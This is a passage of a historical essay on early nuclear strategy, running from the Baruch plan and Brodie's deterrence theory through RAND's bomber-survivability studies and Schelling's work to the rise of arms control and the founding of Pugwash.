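The plan's central idea, international ownership, seems to have emerged from discussions in early 1946. Barnard and colleagues wrote that they had started without a plan and that seeing why inspection failed pointed them to the idea. Earlier thinkers had identified the problem and parts of a solution. To get further, the consultants needed several weeks of full-time work, access to secret plants, and a mix of physicists and managers, a combination nobody had assembled during the war.

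### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on shaping the policy himself, with help from friends who knew little about atomic energy. He presented the result on 14 June, beginning, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

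Baruch kept the Authority but made the terms harsher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up anything comparable. Baruch also left mining and refining to private industry, under the Authority's supervision. This weakened one of the best features of the original plan, because the existence of a mine not run by the Authority would no longer prove a violation.

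Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, which probably mattered little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway, and the other countries would be free to go to war with or without a vote. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, raised a more serious objection, which was about the order of the stages. He thought the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

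The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States, the only country with the bomb, would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the others were doing. Historians believe the Soviet government did not expect Washington to accept.

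Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and, like the Soviet Union, continued the talks for propaganda. In December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions amounted to a veto because no system of control could work without the Soviet Union.

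### Brodie's argument for deterrence

While the consultants were still at work, Bernard Brodie and four colleagues at Yale were circulating a draft book on what the bomb meant for war and diplomacy. The book, *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), relied on published sources such as newspapers, mining yearbooks and the official history of the bomb project. One surviving copy of the draft, dated 15 February, is marked as the property of General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff.

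Brodie began by arguing that one to ten atomic bombs could destroy any city in the world, and he saw no prospect of an adequate defence. Admiral Chester Nimitz had said that people had always found a counter to every new weapon. Brodie, who had written a history of naval technology, replied that most of these counters had only reduced the damage. On the best day of London's defence against German flying bombs, 101 approached England and only four reached the city. Brodie wrote that London's survivors would not have considered this a good record if those four had been atomic bombs.

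Distance gave no protection either. A conventional bomber had to return and fly again to be worth its cost, but one atomic bomb would justify a one-way flight. This put every great power within reach of the others. A larger arsenal would also stop helping beyond a certain point. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy a country's economy, a side with 6,000 would have little advantage over a side with 2,000.

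These claims seemed to support Oppenheimer's view that the atomic bomb was a weapon for aggressors. Brodie answered that this was true only if the aggressor did not need to fear retaliation. A country that destroyed its enemy's cities and lost its own a few hours or days later would gain nothing worth having, even if it won the war. He wrote that "the prediction is more important than the fact," meaning that retaliation did not have to be certain as long as the attacker could see that there was a good chance of it.

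A simple calculation, which is not Brodie's own, shows why a modest chance can be enough. Suppose an attacker expects to gain G if nobody retaliates and to lose L if somebody does, and puts the probability of retaliation at p. Attacking is a bad bet when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which is the same as

p > G / (G + L).

If the loss would be nine times the gain, any probability of retaliation above one in ten should deter the attack. Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of that probability, so a country that can retaliate but keeps this secret may fail to deter anyone.

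Brodie concluded that the first task of American security policy was to guarantee that the country could retaliate in kind. Armed forces had existed chiefly to win wars, but he argued that their chief purpose now had to be averting them.

Brodie recognised that the means of retaliation had to stay intact, but he said less about how to guarantee this. He remarked in a footnote that bombs are generally not used against each other. If an attacker did use them that way and succeeded, p would fall close to zero. Estimating how many bombers would survive such an attack required a detailed study of airfields, warning times and bombing accuracy, which Brodie had not done.

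Brodie also admitted that deterrence might not restrain a mad or desperate ruler. He warned that the bomb might discourage open attacks on the strongest states and still not prevent "the political crises out of which wars generally develop" (quoted in Krepon 2014, *Brodie at the Beginning*). He did not explain how a government should behave in such a crisis when both sides had bombs.

The draft's forecasts hold up well. Brodie thought that other countries would be producing bombs in quantity within five to ten years, which was a little too long for the Soviet Union but much more accurate than Groves's estimate of twenty years. Groves believed that the United States and its allies could control most of the world's high-grade uranium. Brodie argued from the geology that poorer ores would do, because mining was a tiny part of the cost of a bomb. He was trained in naval history, had no secret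 information, and had studied the subject for only about six months.

### Could better preparation have saved the plan?

There is a good case that the Americans failed because they were unprepared. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study covers 1944 to 1951, describe policymaking full of confusion and rivalry. When Stimson proposed an approach to the Soviet Union in September 1945, some at the meeting thought he wanted to give Moscow the bomb. Byrnes offended powerful members of Congress by leaving them out. Secrecy kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from challenging Groves's belief in a long American monopoly, and that belief made an arms race look less urgent. Even Truman did not know how many bombs the country had. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack that called for 196 bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

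Many of these faults might have been avoided with more time. The consultants' progress in seven weeks suggests that serious study could produce useful results quickly, and a group that started in 1944 could have tested denaturing and worked out a fairer order of stages before the two governments fell out.

Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless think the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed much about Soviet military weakness. American leaders wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Stalin was committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

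Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the evidence about Stalin is weaker than the evidence about Washington, and Gromyko's recollection came long after the event. They also list far greater worry among policymakers about an arms race as one of the changes that might have rescued international control. Better preparation could have contributed to that worry, so the two explanations overlap.

Still, the second explanation is stronger. Baruch's changes made the American offer worse, but even the original plan would have sent foreign geologists across the Soviet Union and placed foreign-run plants there while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time. Two of the Yale scholars had seen the difficulty before the talks began. Brodie wrote that the Soviet Union had little reason to accept regulation until it could start from equality in both the number of bombs and the ability to make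 them. Frederick Dunn, who wrote the introduction, concluded from earlier attempts to limit armaments, including the naval treaty of 1922, that the ingenuity of a scheme mattered less than whether it suited the existing balance between the powers.

More preparation would probably have helped most with finding a smaller agreement. Barnard and colleagues presented the choice as international control or national atomic armament, and Baruch and Gromyko each proposed to settle the whole problem in one treaty. When their proposals failed, neither government had a more modest one ready.

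## How did deterrence theory develop at RAND?

Brodie had left open how a bomber force could survive an attack aimed at it. Researchers at RAND took up that problem in the 1950s, starting with a seemingly routine question about where to put airfields.

### A research organisation for the Air Force

Civilian scientists had been so useful during the war that General Henry Arnold, the commander of the army's air forces, did not want to lose them. On 1 March 1946 the air forces signed a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company to house an independent group of civilians, according to RAND's 2021 history of its work on air bases. The group was called Project RAND, short for "research and development", and its first publication was a design for a satellite. The group had about 200 staff by early 1948. That May it left Douglas and became a non-profit corporation, with the new US Air Force as its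 main client.

RAND hired mathematicians, physicists, engineers, economists and social scientists. James Digby, who joined early, recalls in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996) that most of them knew little about formal air strategy. Edwin Paxson, a mathematician, had the library order the works of Sun Tzu, and a colleague organised games of Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players cannot see each other's pieces. Paxson also led RAND's first large study of an air campaign against the Soviet Union, which he called a "systems analysis". Unlike most wartime operations research, it compared whole forces that did not yet exist, including their aircraft, bases, costs and likely losses.

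The Air Force let RAND choose many of its own subjects, but only within limits, because the Air Force funded the work. *Early RAND* (Digby, 2001) collects the memories of former staff. One, Edward Barlow, remembers that RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, wanted no other client and that researchers did not discuss their findings outside Air Force circles. In 1960 Barlow told Collbohm that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something else. Collbohm said he could, but there would be no money to pay him.

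Air Force funding probably influenced RAND's questions more than its answers. It did not dictate the answers, since RAND concluded in its best-known study that the Air Force's plans were wrong. But RAND's researchers had good reason to ask how the Air Force could protect its bombers, and less reason to ask whether it needed so many or whether an agreement with the Soviet Union could make them safer.

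### The air-base study

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, should choose its overseas bases. Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, offered the problem to Albert Wohlstetter, a new part-time consultant. Wohlstetter had studied mathematical logic, managed quality control in a wartime factory and worked for a company that tried to mass-produce houses. According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), he thought the question dull until he had spent a weekend on it. The economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and the aeronautical engineer Robert Lutz joined him.

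The Air Force's main bomber would be the B-47, which could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling. Bases in the United States were at least 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of its roughly 1,600 B-47s on 30 bases in the United States and move them to about 70 overseas bases once war began.

Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, known by its number, R-266, judged bases by four distances: to the targets, to the best points for entering Soviet air defences, to sources of supply, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack. Being close to the enemy helped with the first two and hurt with the last. They compared four main ways of operating the bombers:

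1. Advanced overseas bases. The bombers move close to the Soviet Union and fly from there throughout the war. Their flights are short, but Soviet bombers can reach them with very little warning.
2. Intermediate overseas bases. The bombers fly from farther back. They need more refuelling but are still outside the American radar network, so they have almost the same trouble escaping an attack.
3. American bases with refuelling in the air. The bombers are safer, but much of the budget goes on tanker aircraft.
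4. American bases with refuelling on the ground overseas. The bombers stop abroad only briefly, for two or three hours at the bases nearest the enemy.

Tankers were an expensive way to extend a bomber's range. A B-47 force refuelled in the air cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as at 1,750, and ten times as much at 5,200. A refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a B-47 wing, excluding the cost of defending the base and repairing damage. A campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets would have cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling.

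With the defences planned for 1956, a Soviet attack with 120 bombs on the Strategic Air Command's American bases could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers. The loss would fall below 20 per cent if the crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, but crews at most of the overseas bases would not have time to do so.

Wohlstetter and colleagues could not know how many bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956, so they checked how much each option depended on that number. If Soviet forces used 30 bombs against the bombers, the advanced bases did better than air refuelling and worse than ground refuelling. If they used 120, the advanced bases became as expensive as air refuelling. The intermediate bases did worst. The cost of ground refuelling changed relatively little, because most of the bombers would be away from the refuelling bases when the bombs fell. This was a strong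 reason to prefer it even without a good estimate of Soviet strength.

The study also changed the measure of good value from the cost of each bomber the Air Force bought to the cost of each bomber that survived to fight. The team calculated that extra defences for the overseas bases would raise the first cost by 30 per cent but lower the second by 35 per cent, so an official who considered only the first would have wrongly rejected the defences.

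R-266 was still a study of how to fight a war cheaply. It took the planned bombers as given, used Soviet industry as the target in most of its calculations, and did not explicitly discuss what vulnerable bases meant for deterrence. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst writing in RAND's anniversary volume, thinks Air Force planners had implicitly assumed they would get enough warning to launch their bombers before the Soviet bombers took off. The safety of the bases hardly mattered under that assumption. Many officers resisted the findings, but after months of briefings the Air Force accepted the main recommendation in late 1953, before the full report was finished.

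### From owning bombs to surviving an attack

In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be useless against an intercontinental missile, which would arrive with essentially no warning. Flying the bombers away would no longer save them. The team began a second study, this time about deterrence itself.

RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) argues that a larger or more modern air force is not enough to deter an attack. One atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy many modern jets on the ground. A large but unprotected force would invite an attack, because the Soviet Union could win by striking first and only by striking first.

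The researchers tested this by planning Soviet attacks in detail on maps, with routes, altitudes and winds. In one attack, set in 1961, 500 bombers flew straight over the Arctic, and American radar detected them more than four hours before they reached their targets. Most of the American aircraft survived the first wave, but only 12 per cent got off the ground ready for combat. The other survivors would need fuel, crews or repairs, and a second wave might destroy them before they were ready. Soviet bombers could also do better by flying around the radar line over the Pacific. Official war games had missed this problem, partly because they tended to send the attackers straight into the defences.

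RAND recommended about fifty measures, including better warning, aircraft shelters and spare airfields, which would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the Strategic Air Command and its defence. The researchers did not try to find the best size for the force, but they said the measures were worth the cost at every size they examined.

### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

These studies were secret, but Wohlstetter (1958) made their argument public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, and *Foreign Affairs* printed a version in January 1959. He argued against the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. He quoted a journalist, Richard Rovere, who had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with missiles to carry them and the Americans had ten old bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. Wohlstetter replied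 that Rovere had assumed the ten bombers would arrive. He put the chance of any one of them surviving such an attack at about one in a million, even if each had its own airfield and a very strong shelter.

A force that is meant to strike second has to clear six hurdles, which Wohlstetter listed in order:

1. It must operate in peacetime for years, at a cost the country can afford and without dangerous accidents or false alarms.
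2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. The country's leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order to the forces.
4. The bombers or missiles must have the range to reach enemy territory.
5. They must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
6. They must destroy their targets even if the enemy has built shelters or moved people out of the cities.

No weapon then planned was best at every hurdle. Mobile missiles, for example, might survive an attack well, but scattering them on the roads would make accidents more likely and alarm the allies whose roads they used.

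A simplified calculation shows why the second hurdle matters so much. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from RAND:

weapons delivered in reply = weapons owned × share surviving × share launched × share getting through.

Suppose a country has 500 bombers carrying one weapon each. After an attack, it can launch 80 per cent of the surviving bombers, and half of those get through. If only a tenth survive, the country delivers 500 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20 weapons. If 60 per cent survive, it delivers 120. It would need 3,000 bombers to deliver 120 weapons if only a tenth survived. If protection cost as much as 5 per cent of the force, the country could buy 475 protected bombers instead of 500 unprotected ones and still deliver 114 weapons.

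The same 500 bombers would deliver 200 weapons if they struck first. An enemy who counted aircraft would see the same force in every case, whether it could retaliate with 20 weapons or 120. The calculation probably overstates what the weaker force could deliver, because air defences can concentrate on the few bombers that survive.

The number of weapons needed for deterrence depends on how much the enemy is willing to lose, which RAND could not calculate. Patrick Blackett, whose optimism Wohlstetter had criticised, attacked this part of the argument in 1962. He thought Wohlstetter had not considered the consequences of nuclear war deeply enough, or ever imagined himself ordering the nuclear attack that he seemed to think a sane Soviet leader might order.

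Wohlstetter argued that leaders compare the risk of attacking with the risk of their other choices, and that in a bad enough crisis an attack might look like the lesser danger. He did not think a Soviet attack was imminent. His main historical example was Pearl Harbor, which his wife, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, was studying at RAND. In 1941 Japanese planners had debated whether their chances of success were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, and most thought they were below even. They attacked anyway because they expected that waiting would ruin them. American officers had dismissed the possibility of an attack because the risks for Japan seemed too great.

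The example shows that a government can take such a gamble, but it is weak evidence of how likely the Soviet government was to take one, because Japan was facing an oil embargo and had no atomic bombs to fear. Zarate and Sokolski defend the Wohlstetters' approach as prudent planning against a possibility. But such planning has no obvious stopping point, since analysts can nearly always imagine a cleverer attack. The best argument for RAND's recommendations was their low cost. A government could think an attack unlikely and still consider 5 per cent a reasonable price for making one less attractive.

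### Fear and accidents

Wohlstetter mainly asked whether a deliberate aggressor might see an advantage in striking first. Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent a year at RAND from 1958, asked whether two countries could end up at war when neither wanted one. He published *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* as a RAND paper in 1958. It opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear.

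A simple model, cruder than Schelling's own, captures the main idea. Suppose that a country loses nothing if there is no war, loses a if it strikes first, and loses b if it waits and the enemy strikes first, where b is larger than a. If it puts the probability of an enemy attack at q, waiting costs it qb on average and attacking costs it a. Striking first is the better bet when

q > a/b.

If both forces are vulnerable, the side that strikes first destroys most of the weapons that could hurt it, so a might be 20 and b might be 100. A country then has reason to start a war if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 20 per cent. If both forces can survive an attack, striking first achieves little, so a might be 90 while b is still 100, and the country would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming before it had reason to strike.

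A false alarm is most dangerous when it takes little suspicion to make a government act. A mistaken radar report can then lead one side to prepare its bombers, which makes the other side more suspicious. If it takes more suspicion to make them act, both governments can wait and check the report. The United States could therefore benefit if Soviet weapons were also safe from attack, an idea that became important in arms control.

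The model leaves out politics. It treats each country as a single decision-maker with no allies, generals or voters, and the two countries' only source of conflict is the danger they pose to each other. In a real crisis, q would depend on what the dispute was about and how well the leaders understood each other, and RAND had no reliable way to estimate it. Analysts could use the model to identify which kinds of force make a crisis more dangerous, but not to explain why the crisis arose or how to settle it. R-266 had treated politics just as narrowly, mostly as a risk that allies might refuse the use of their airfields.

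Protecting the bombers could also create new dangers. Wohlstetter noted that keeping more armed aircraft in the air would increase the risk of an accident. To handle false alarms, his team proposed a procedure called "Fail-Safe". Bombers would take off on an uncertain warning, fly to a set point and turn back unless explicitly ordered to go on, so they would not attack if communications failed.

In 1958 Fred Iklé, a social scientist at RAND, worked with a psychiatrist, Gerald Aronson, and a statistician, Albert Madansky, to study the risk that a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or without authorization. No such detonation had ever happened, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If the risk were 3 in 10,000 each time crews handled a weapon, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of no detonations in 10,000 handlings, since (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 is about 0.05.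 The next 10,000 handlings would then produce three detonations on average. These figures are illustrative, but the reasoning applied to the Air Force, which was planning to move more weapons more often.

Aronson worked on the risk that a disturbed or disobedient person might set off a weapon on purpose. The three researchers proposed requiring at least two people to arm a weapon and fitting weapons with coded locks. Zarate and Sokolski credit them with the concept behind "permissive action links", which keep a warhead from working until someone enters the right code. Engineers at the American weapons laboratories developed the locks, and in June 1962 President John Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

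### What could someone have worked out in 1940?

People could have studied the central idea without nuclear weapons. Frisch and Peierls had already proposed deterrence by retaliation in 1940. Air forces had been attacking each other's airfields since 1914, when a British naval aircraft destroyed a German airship at its base in Düsseldorf. Anyone who combined these facts could have seen that a bomber force might be destroyed before it could retaliate. Multiplying the shares takes only arithmetic, and finding the threshold for striking first takes only simple algebra. The Franck Report's warning about attacks made out of fear was close to Schelling's point. Statisticians in 1940 could have explained why a short record without accidents proves little.

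Choosing between actual forces, however, required detailed figures. The case for ground refuelling depended on the B-47's range, the price of tankers, the coverage of American radar and the damage a bomb did to parked aircraft. Nobody could have supplied these figures in 1940, when Frisch and Peierls were wrong even about how much uranium a bomb needed. Even accurate figures went out of date. The recommendation to rely on warning and evacuation made sense against bombers but failed against missiles. Iklé's group also needed to know how crews stored, moved and armed the weapons before it could say where to put a lock.

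Secrecy kept many able people from doing this kind of work even after the weapons existed. Blackett had won a Nobel Prize in physics but had no access to the secret information, and in a 1956 book he doubted a report that American designers could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. The report was true, and Wohlstetter pointed out that this invalidated Blackett's calculations.

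Much of the theory could therefore have existed before the bomb, though it would not necessarily have. Even after 1945, the Air Force had most of the relevant facts and still planned to move its bombers to where the Soviets could easily attack them. Wohlstetter's team reached the principle by working on a practical problem about airfields, and did not fully apply it to deterrence until 1956. A group with the same skills and access could have begun in 1946, when the question was already clear, although there were few Soviet threats to measure.

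## How did arms control become a field on both sides of the Cold War?

RAND's work on surprise attack had led to the conclusion that the United States would be safer if Soviet weapons could survive an attack too, which was awkward for an organisation that worked for the Air Force. Between 1958 and 1961, academics in the United States and Britain worked out how two rivals in this position could usefully cooperate, and they called it arms control. Scientists then spent about ten years arguing over it with Soviet colleagues.

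### The break with disarmament

After the Baruch plan failed, governments kept negotiating over disarmament but usually proposed large cuts on terms the other side would refuse. Harold Stassen, who became Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament in 1955, sought smaller measures, such as aerial inspection and a freeze on nuclear weapons. According to *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supported such ideas only if the United States did not have to concede too much and gained prestige abroad.

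In November 1958 ten governments, five from each side of the Cold War, sent experts to Geneva to discuss how to prevent a surprise attack. William Foster, who led the American delegation, had helped direct the Gaither Committee, a 1957 inquiry into how to protect the United States from nuclear attack. Albert Wohlstetter and Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who had been the committee's staff director, went with him. The Western experts brought papers on what cameras, radar and inspectors could detect. The Soviet side wanted to discuss cutting the number of foreign troops in Europe and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. The two sides never agreed on what the meeting was about, and it broke up in less than six weeks. The Norwegian strategist Johan Holst, whom Adler cites, observed that the Western delegates often said they expected to convince the other side by logical argument.

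The Americans had not settled the logic themselves. Inspectors who watch an airfield can give warning of an attack, but they can also help an attacker find the bombers, and a false warning might start a war. Thomas Schelling, then at RAND, thought it more useful to ask what each kind of weapon was good for. A missile that could hit only cities was in a sense defensive, because its owner gained nothing by firing it first. A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles gave both sides a reason to fire first. This reversed the usual moral ranking, in which attacking weapons is better than attacking people.

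Others had come close to this view. In May 1956 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed articles by C. W. Sherwin and Warren Amster, who wanted forces that could survive an attack and retaliate slowly. But these proposals were scattered, and the people making them had no seminar or journal of their own in which to develop them.

In 1960, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran a summer study near Boston, and professors at Harvard and MIT began a joint seminar on arms control. The academy's journal, *Daedalus*, devoted its autumn issue to the subject. Its contributors included Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb who distrusted most proposed agreements, and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued for unilateral disarmament. An enlarged version came out as a book early in 1961. It sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, which according to Adler was unprecedented for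 such a specialised work.

Two more books appeared in 1961. Schelling, who had moved to Harvard, wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* with Morton Halperin, a political scientist in his early twenties. Their book grew out of the summer study, and members of the Harvard-MIT seminar discussed it in draft. In London, the Australian scholar Hedley Bull wrote *The Control of the Arms Race* for the Institute for Strategic Studies, founded three years earlier.

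### The theory's three aims

Schelling and Halperin defined the three aims of arms control as making war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for. They used the term for every kind of military cooperation between potential enemies that serves at least one of them.

The cooperation could be a treaty, an unspoken understanding, or a step that one government took in the hope that the other would copy it. A country that moved its bombers to safer bases without consulting anyone could be practising arms control. Schelling and Halperin treated the arms race as a game that von Neumann's theorem did not cover, because both players could lose.

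Bull agreed that enemies could cooperate over weapons but expected less from it. He thought arms races were more often a result of political conflict than its cause, so an agreement on weapons could not replace settling the underlying dispute. He also doubted that a world with few weapons would necessarily be more secure. Bull's book is a useful corrective to the work of American theorists, who had picked up from RAND the habit of treating the two governments as calculating players with no particular quarrel.

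### A case for more weapons

The theory's most surprising claim was that adding weapons can make war less likely. A calculation with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose two countries each have 100 bombers on five airfields. Each bomber carries one bomb, and two bombs are almost certain to destroy an airfield. Whichever country strikes first can wipe out the other's force with ten bombers and have 90 left. If a disarmament treaty halves both forces but leaves the bombers on the same airfields, the attacker still needs only ten bombers and has 40 left, while the victim has almost nothing. The treaty therefore barely reduces the incentive to strike first.

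Suppose instead that each country replaces its bombers with 200 missiles in separate underground silos, and that an incoming missile has a 30 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If one country fires everything, the other keeps

200 × (1 − 0.3) = 140 missiles,

and the attacker has none. A smaller attack does not help. If each missile carries w warheads, and each warhead has a probability k of destroying one enemy missile, then firing one missile costs the attacker one missile and the victim wk missiles on average. When the forces start out equal, a first strike puts the attacker ahead only if

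wk > 1.

On average, an attacker destroys 0.3 missiles in silos for each weapon it uses (wk = 0.3), compared with about ten bombers on crowded airfields. The condition also shows why missiles with several accurate warheads later worried arms controllers so much. A missile carrying three warheads, each with a 50 per cent chance of destroying a missile in its silo, would destroy 1.5 on average (wk = 1.5).

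An agreement that leaves both sides with large protected forces is also easier to verify than a disarmament treaty, because inspectors can be far less thorough. If one country hides 20 extra missiles and uses them in its attack, the other still has about 136 left instead of 140. If both had agreed to keep none, the same 20 missiles would give the country that hid them a nuclear monopoly.

A serious weakness of the argument is that the three aims can conflict. Two hundred silos are expensive, and 140 surviving missiles would kill far more people than a few surviving bombers. If the larger forces would do four times as much damage in a war, they reduce the expected harm only if they make war less than a quarter as likely. Nobody could measure the probability of war. Arms controllers could reply that damage stops rising in proportion to the number of weapons once an attacker has enough to destroy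 every large city, as Brodie had pointed out in 1946. But this is also a reason to build far fewer than the thousands of warheads both countries later built.

Many officers disliked the theory for a different reason. It seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces, and should not defend its own cities even if it could. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, writes that most senior officers thought the theory "odd".

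### An agency, and later the universities

Eisenhower had already brought scientists closer to policy decisions. His science advisory committee, formed after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, had 18 members, including Wiesner and the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi. In August 1958 he created the Committee of Principals to coordinate arms control policy. Its members were the secretaries of state and defence, the heads of the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, and the president's science adviser.

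Kennedy wanted a separate organisation with its own staff. On 26 September 1961 he signed the law that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, with Foster as its first director. Congress authorised up to $10 million for it, when the country was spending about $50 billion a year on its armed forces. The agency's staff numbered in the low hundreds. It prepared negotiating positions, paid for outside research and took part in the talks, but it had to win over much larger departments that often wanted the weapons it hoped to limit. The government merged it into the State Department in 1999.

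Universities were slower to create permanent posts. For most of the 1960s the academics who advised on arms control had other jobs, and Paul Doty, one of the most active, was a Harvard biochemist. Stanford and Cornell started programmes around 1970. Doty founded one at Harvard in 1973 with money from the Ford Foundation, which also supported several other universities. Later in the decade a further Ford grant, of about $4 million, helped make the Harvard programme a permanent centre.

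These dates suggest that arms control expertise began to develop before most of the institutions set up to produce it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, the NPT and the first agreements on strategic weapons all came before most of the university centres were founded, or within a couple of years of the earliest. The people who worked on these agreements had mostly trained in physics, economics, law or chemistry and had learned arms control in seminars, on government panels and in negotiations, while the centres trained their successors.

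### Adler's account of an expert community

Adler argues that this network of Americans supplied the ideas that both superpowers later adopted in the 1972 treaty on missile defence. He treats the network as an epistemic community, which *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) defines as a group whose members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging what is true, and a policy enterprise. Most arms controllers wanted to prevent nuclear war, thought that vulnerable forces made it more likely, trusted calculation and formal models, and favoured measures that kept retaliation possible.

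Haas expects such expert groups to gain influence when governments face a technical problem they cannot interpret for themselves. Nuclear strategy is a good example because no government had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to base their expectations on theories. The experts were also hard to check, because nobody could test their theories without fighting a nuclear war.

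Adler does not claim that they agreed on everything. The community was an alliance of factions:

- The strategists, many of them economists from RAND, brought game theory and systems analysis.
- The physicists had worked in the wartime laboratories and then on military studies. MIT alone supplied twenty or more for Project Charles, a study of air defence. Some turned to arms control because they had looked hard at defences and found them wanting. Wiesner wrote that the Gaither study had convinced him that nobody could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war.
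- Other scientists would have preferred disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure.

Arms controllers had a common rival in the strategists who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war. William Borden, an early example, predicted in 1946 that nuclear powers would attack each other's bases and spare the cities. The peace movement was also a rival, though it sometimes helped the arms controllers.

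In Adler's account, ideas about arms control spread by a process like evolution. Experts produced a variety of proposals between the mid-1950s and 1961. Politicians then selected some of them, partly to serve their own interests. The selected ideas became part of government routine, and officials and scientists carried them to Moscow.

The selection is easy to see in Kennedy's appointments. Wiesner became science adviser, the Harvard dean McGeorge Bundy became national security adviser, and Carl Kaysen joined Bundy's staff. Charles Hitch and Henry Rowen went from RAND to the Pentagon. But the administration accepted the theory's argument for protected missiles much more readily than its argument that a limited number would be enough. Wiesner and Kaysen thought fewer than 1,000 Minuteman missiles would be enough, but the administration settled on 1,000, partly because the defence secretary,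 Robert McNamara, did not think Congress would accept fewer.

Adler's account explains why American negotiators in 1969 had such a developed theory to work from. The evidence for the last step, the spread to Moscow, is weaker, consisting largely of the order of events, Soviet publications and conversations with participants. Adler also wrote with support from the Harvard centre that grew out of Doty's programme, and he thanks Schelling for his comments. Part of the evidence for the community's importance therefore comes from its own members, though this does not make the account wrong.

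### The beginnings of Pugwash

The best-known channel to Moscow grew out of a protest against the hydrogen bomb. On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London calling on scientists to meet and discuss how to avert nuclear war. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein, who had signed shortly before he died. Only one signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, worked in a communist country. Russell had sent a draft to the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who did not sign.

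Soviet scientists became interested all the same. A delegation arrived rather unexpectedly at a follow-up meeting in London that August, and the historian Fabian Lüscher found in Soviet records that the Communist Party's leadership had approved its members (in Kraft and Sachse, *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, 2020). The delegation's leader, Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, visited Russell in Wales in October 1956 to plan a larger conference. When Russell asked about the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days earlier, Topchiev replied that it was hard to judge because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other.

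The organisers planned to meet in India but dropped the idea during the Suez crisis. The Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton then offered to pay for a conference at his estate in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and 22 scientists met there in July 1957. Eaton's later friendship with Khrushchev embarrassed the American participants, who began to refuse his money. In *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, Zaidi (2023) defends Eaton's sincerity against historians who have dismissed him as naive and uncritical of the Soviet Union.

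Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in Britain, ran Pugwash as secretary-general from 1959 to 1973. He had left the Manhattan Project when Germany no longer seemed likely to build a bomb. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001), he recalled that scientists had justified the project to themselves by the need to deter Hitler, the argument Frisch and Peierls had made in 1940. Rotblat's experience gave him a reason to distrust deterrence, and many early participants wanted to abolish nuclear weapons rather than make them safer to own.

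### How the private talks worked

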